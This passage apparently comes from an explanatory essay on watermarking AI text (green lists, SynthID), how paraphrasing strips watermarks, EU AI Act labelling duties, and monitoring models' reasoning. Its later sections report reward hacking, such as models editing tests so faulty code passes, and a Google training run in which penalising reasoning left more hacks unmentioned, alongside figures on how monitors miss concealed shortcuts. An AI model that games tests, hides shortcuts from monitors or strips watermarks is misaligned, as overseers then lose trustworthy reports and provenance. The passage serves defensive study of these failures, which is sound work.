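The simplest way to find out whether a company's model wrote a text is to search the company's records. If the search compares meaning, as Lermen and colleagues' search of people's posts did, it should also find many paraphrases. But the company would have to store every conversation, including private ones, and the search would miss text from anyone else's model.

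Suppose a model summarising a customer's email suddenly recommends a particular bank. The company can also rerun the request with one paragraph of the email removed. If the recommendation usually appears with the paragraph and never without it, somebody probably planted an instruction there.

### A planted habit

Mosteller and Wallace had to discover that Hamilton favoured "upon". A provider can instead give its model a habit too faint for readers to notice, and then look for it. This is a watermark. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, described a method based on lists of favoured tokens:

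1. Before the model picks a token, a program uses the previous token to seed a random number generator.
2. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The same previous token always produces the same split.
3. The program raises the model's score for every green token by a fixed amount, δ, and the model then picks a token as usual.

With δ = 2, the odds of a green token rise by a factor of about 7.4. If a green word and a red word were equally likely before the watermark, the model picks the green one 88% of the time with it. After "Barack", however, "Obama" might have a probability of 99.9%. If "Obama" is red and every alternative is green, the model still picks it more than 99% of the time. The watermark therefore has the most effect where several words are plausible.

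Anyone who knows the rule can recreate the lists and count the green tokens, without access to the model. For a text of T tokens, with a share γ of the vocabulary on each green list:

z = (green tokens − γ × T) ÷ √(T × γ × (1 − γ))

Suppose a text has 200 tokens and half of the vocabulary is green. A person who knows nothing about the lists would use about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 7.07. A threshold of z = 4 requires just over 128 green tokens, which such a person would reach by chance about three times in 100,000. In tests with δ = 2, the model's texts averaged 159.5 green tokens, for a z-score of 8.4, and 98.4% of them exceeded the threshold.

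If 1% of texts carried the watermark, about 99.7% of flags would be correct at these rates, compared with 28% for the best detector of disguised blog posts. The false positive rate is calculated from the random lists, not measured on a sample of human writing, so it should not depend on whether somebody writes in a second language. Repetition can raise it, because a phrase that happens to be green counts each time a person uses it. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting each repeated phrase only once.

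The test mostly missed predictable text, such as passages the model had memorised or standard templates. It caught every text in the three quarters of the sample where the model had the most freedom to choose its words.

### The watermark in Gemini

Green lists change how often a model uses particular words in a given context, which can make the text worse. Google's chatbot Gemini uses SynthID-Text, which avoids this on average (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024, *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*).

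The method chooses each token through a knockout tournament. A secret key and the last four tokens determine a set of random scoring functions, each of which gives every token in the vocabulary a 0 or a 1. The program draws candidates according to the model's probabilities and pairs them. In each pair, the candidate with the higher score under the first function wins, with ties broken at random. The program then pairs the winners and compares them under the second function, and so on until one token remains. The team generally used 30 rounds.

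For example, suppose a single round has two candidates, each equally likely to be "fine" or "good". If "fine" scores 1 and "good" scores 0, "fine" wins unless both candidates are "good", so it appears 75% of the time. When the scores are reversed, "good" appears 75% of the time, and when they are equal, each word appears 50% of the time. Over many contexts, each word still appears half the time, but the chosen word scores 1 in 62.5% of cases, compared with 50% for text written without the key. The detector measures this excess by averaging the scores over the whole text.

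Google tested the watermarking method on about 20 million live Gemini responses, some watermarked and some not. The thumbs-up rates differed by 0.01% and the thumbs-down rates by 0.02%, and neither difference was statistically significant. This is good evidence that users did not notice the watermark, although it comes only from those who chose to rate a response.

Progress in language models may make watermarking harder. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger and more advanced models tend to spread probability over fewer possible next words, which leaves less room for a watermark. If only one word is possible, watermarking can't affect the choice.

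### What rewriting removes

Replacing a watermarked token damages the signal twice. The new token is green only by chance, and it also changes the lists for the tokens that follow. If each list depends on the previous k tokens, and somebody replaces tokens at random, then:

share of the signal left = (1 − share of tokens replaced)^(k + 1)

The table applies this to the average 200-token text from the green-list example. The threshold is still 4.

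| Tokens replaced | z-score, list set by one token | z-score, list set by four tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| 10% | 6.8 | 5.0 |
| 15% | 6.1 | 3.7 |
| 30% | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 0.3 |

Using more of the preceding tokens to set each list makes the watermark easier to damage but the rule harder for an outsider to work out. If each list depends on only one token, an outsider can infer many of the lists by counting which words tend to follow which. The watermark is harder to remove from longer texts. In a 1,000-token text with lists set by one token, the z-score would still be 4.7 after somebody replaced half of the text.

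Experiments also show that light editing leaves much of the signal. *ByteMark* (2026) tested several watermarks after deleting about 15% of the words or inserting 15% more tokens at random. The AUC stayed above 0.95 for both the green-list method and SynthID. But a detector with a high AUC can still miss many edited texts at its old threshold. In the table, replacing 15% of the tokens lowers the average z-score to 3.7 when each green list depends on four tokens. More than half of such texts would fall below the threshold, even though nearly all would still score higher than human writing. The provider could lower the threshold, but that would produce more false positives.

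Paraphrasing damages watermarks because it changes most sequences of words. *VOW* (2026) found it far more harmful than replacing words with synonyms, and none of the watermarks tested remained reliably detectable afterwards. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) reported better results with a watermark for models that route each token through a few of many smaller networks. After a small language model paraphrased the text, the watermark was still detectable in 34.9% of texts from one model and 57.0% from another.

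The worst result for SynthID comes from *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026), in which only one of 59 detected watermarks survived paraphrasing. The watermark was barely detectable to begin with, which made it easy to remove. Before paraphrasing, the detector found it in only about 20% of the texts, and it wrongly flagged 5.4% of texts without a watermark. The study used a version of SynthID from MarkLLM, a research toolkit, so these error rates may not apply to Google's own service.

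Watermarks are therefore most useful against people who don't rewrite the text. AI-text detectors have an advantage against those who do, because a language model's paraphrase is still AI text. A missing watermark is not evidence of a human author, since the text may come from a model that doesn't add one. A watermark isn't proof of origin either, because somebody who learned the watermarking rule could forge it and frame a provider for text its model never generated. Dathathri and colleagues list forgery among the known attacks.

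### Marking duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act now requires companies to identify some AI-generated content. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules* that the duties apply from 2 August 2026 to companies that make AI systems and companies that use them. But BriefTea's *EU forces AI firms to label synthetic content from today* gives 2 December as the date for marking AI output. A transition period for systems already on the market would explain the difference.

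Publishers must label deepfakes and AI-generated text on matters of public interest, and chatbots must tell users that they are talking to an AI system. Published text is exempt from labelling if a person has reviewed it and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it. IRIS Legal Observations' *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* explains that news organisations can rely on their existing review procedures to qualify. A newspaper that edits a model's draft may therefore not have to label it.

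The European Commission published a code of practice in June 2026 to help companies comply. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, the code is voluntary, but the duties are mandatory. The Commission said separate guidelines would explain how the duties apply to machine-readable marks and whether companies can show compliance without following a code.

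In August, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reported that Anthropic had set out how it would mark Claude's text, and that experts had rejected claims that watermarking makes AI writing worse. If most large providers add marks, unaltered text from their models will become easier to identify. The Act's marking duties will help much less with text that somebody has paraphrased with an open model, because it is hard to make everyone who runs such a model add a watermark.

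### Training against a monitor

A watermark can show that a model wrote something, but not whether the model behaved well. To check its behavior, providers use monitors that read the model's answers and often its written reasoning. A common kind of misconduct in programming is reward hacking, in which a model earns a good grade without doing the task, for example by changing a test so that a faulty program passes. Models often write about this openly in their reasoning.

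Penalising a model during training whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut can teach it to take shortcuts without mentioning them. Training tries many responses and makes the ones with high rewards more likely, which is the same kind of search that the obfuscator Mutant-X runs when it keeps whichever edits lower an attributor's confidence. Suppose an honest attempt earns six points on average, a shortcut earns ten, and the penalty for mentioning a shortcut is five. A shortcut that the model mentions then earns five points, less than an honest attempt, but one that it doesn't mention still earns ten. The penalty may work if the model settles on honest attempts before it happens to try an unmentioned shortcut. Otherwise, training will favour unmentioned shortcuts.

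Google reported a case of this in October 2026. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the model's solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

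The table applies these figures to a hypothetical model that began with 100 hacks, assuming that the number of hacks rose in proportion to the signs of them.

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Hacks not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |

The model's conduct had got worse, but a monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a 61% improvement. One that recognised every mention, however brief, would still have shown an improvement of about 10%.

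Google also ran a control, which the 2012 experiment on human disguise lacked. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in such mentions, although it comes from one small run. The penalty may not have caused the rise in hacking, since training can reward successful shortcuts without it. Dragan and Popa cite the result to illustrate why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

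### How a model differs from a writer in hiding

Alice disguises her letter so that Bob won't identify her, but training can produce the same effect in a model without any such intention. If shortcuts that the model doesn't mention in its text happen to receive more reward, training makes them more common, even if the model has no information about a monitor. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a way to measure such pressures by examining which features of training make a given trait spread.

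This doesn't rule out deliberate hiding. Apollo Research found that reasoning about oversight became more common during training, in games as well as in safety tests, and warns that models may not keep putting such reasoning into words. Models also differ in how well they control what their reasoning contains. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro does this better than any current model. Nobody knew this when it was released because the benchmark for measuring such control did not exist yet.

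A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning will miss a shortcut that the reasoning doesn't mention, whether or not the model meant to hide it, but what the provider should do depends on the cause. If a training penalty caused the omission, removing the penalty from future training should help. If the model is reasoning about the monitor, it may also hide things in situations that training never covered.

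Another difference is that Bob wants to know who wrote the letter, while the provider wants to know what the model did. Burrows's Delta would be little help to the provider, because a model can use the same style whether or not it has cheated. But a shortcut, unlike Alice's disguise, has to change something besides the wording, such as a test file, and that change remains even if the reasoning never mentions it.

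Finally, the provider controls the rewards, so if it finds that training is rewarding concealment, it can change the training. Bob can't make Alice less interested in hiding, so he has to keep improving his attributor.

### Monitors that training never sees

Text rewritten by Mutant-X seldom evaded attribution classifiers that had not guided its search. A provider should likewise keep some monitors out of training, so that the model cannot adapt to them.

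The held-out monitor should use different evidence, not just a different program. If a model's reasoning doesn't mention a shortcut, a second program that reads only the reasoning has no more evidence of it than the first.

A monitor can also affect training indirectly. Suppose it misses one misbehaving model in ten, and a company responds to each warning by discarding the model and training another in the same way. If every new model misbehaves too, and the monitor's errors are independent, there is a 65% chance that one of the first ten will pass. The company would then have selected a model that the monitor misses, even though it never used the monitor to set a reward. The company should therefore look for the cause of a warning before it trains a replacement.

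### Checking what the model did

In Google's run, the evidence that hacking had increased came from the model's solutions. Suppose an automatic check of the finished code catches 70% of hacks, whether or not the reasoning mentions them, and a reasoning monitor recognises every mention of a hack. The table combines the invented 70% figure and this perfect monitor with Google's results.

| Monitor | Hacks caught at the start | Hacks caught at the end |
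|---|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 88.8% | 63.6% |
| Code only | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| Both | 96.6% | 89.1% |

The real benefit would be smaller if the hacks missing from the model's reasoning are the hardest to spot in the code. Even so, the reasoning is worth reading while it is informative, because it can reveal a plan before the model acts on it. It may become less informative as models change. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) repeats a report that OpenAI's Astra model would do some of its reasoning outside the usual step-by-step process, which could leave less for a monitor to read.

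Checks on actions can fail in the same way as checks on reasoning. If a provider penalises every change to a test file, the model may learn to write a program that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers without touching the file. Providers still have to penalise some bad actions, because training would otherwise reward them, so they also need checks that don't affect the reward. For example, they could run the finished program on tests the model has never seen, or have people inspect a random sample of the model's work.
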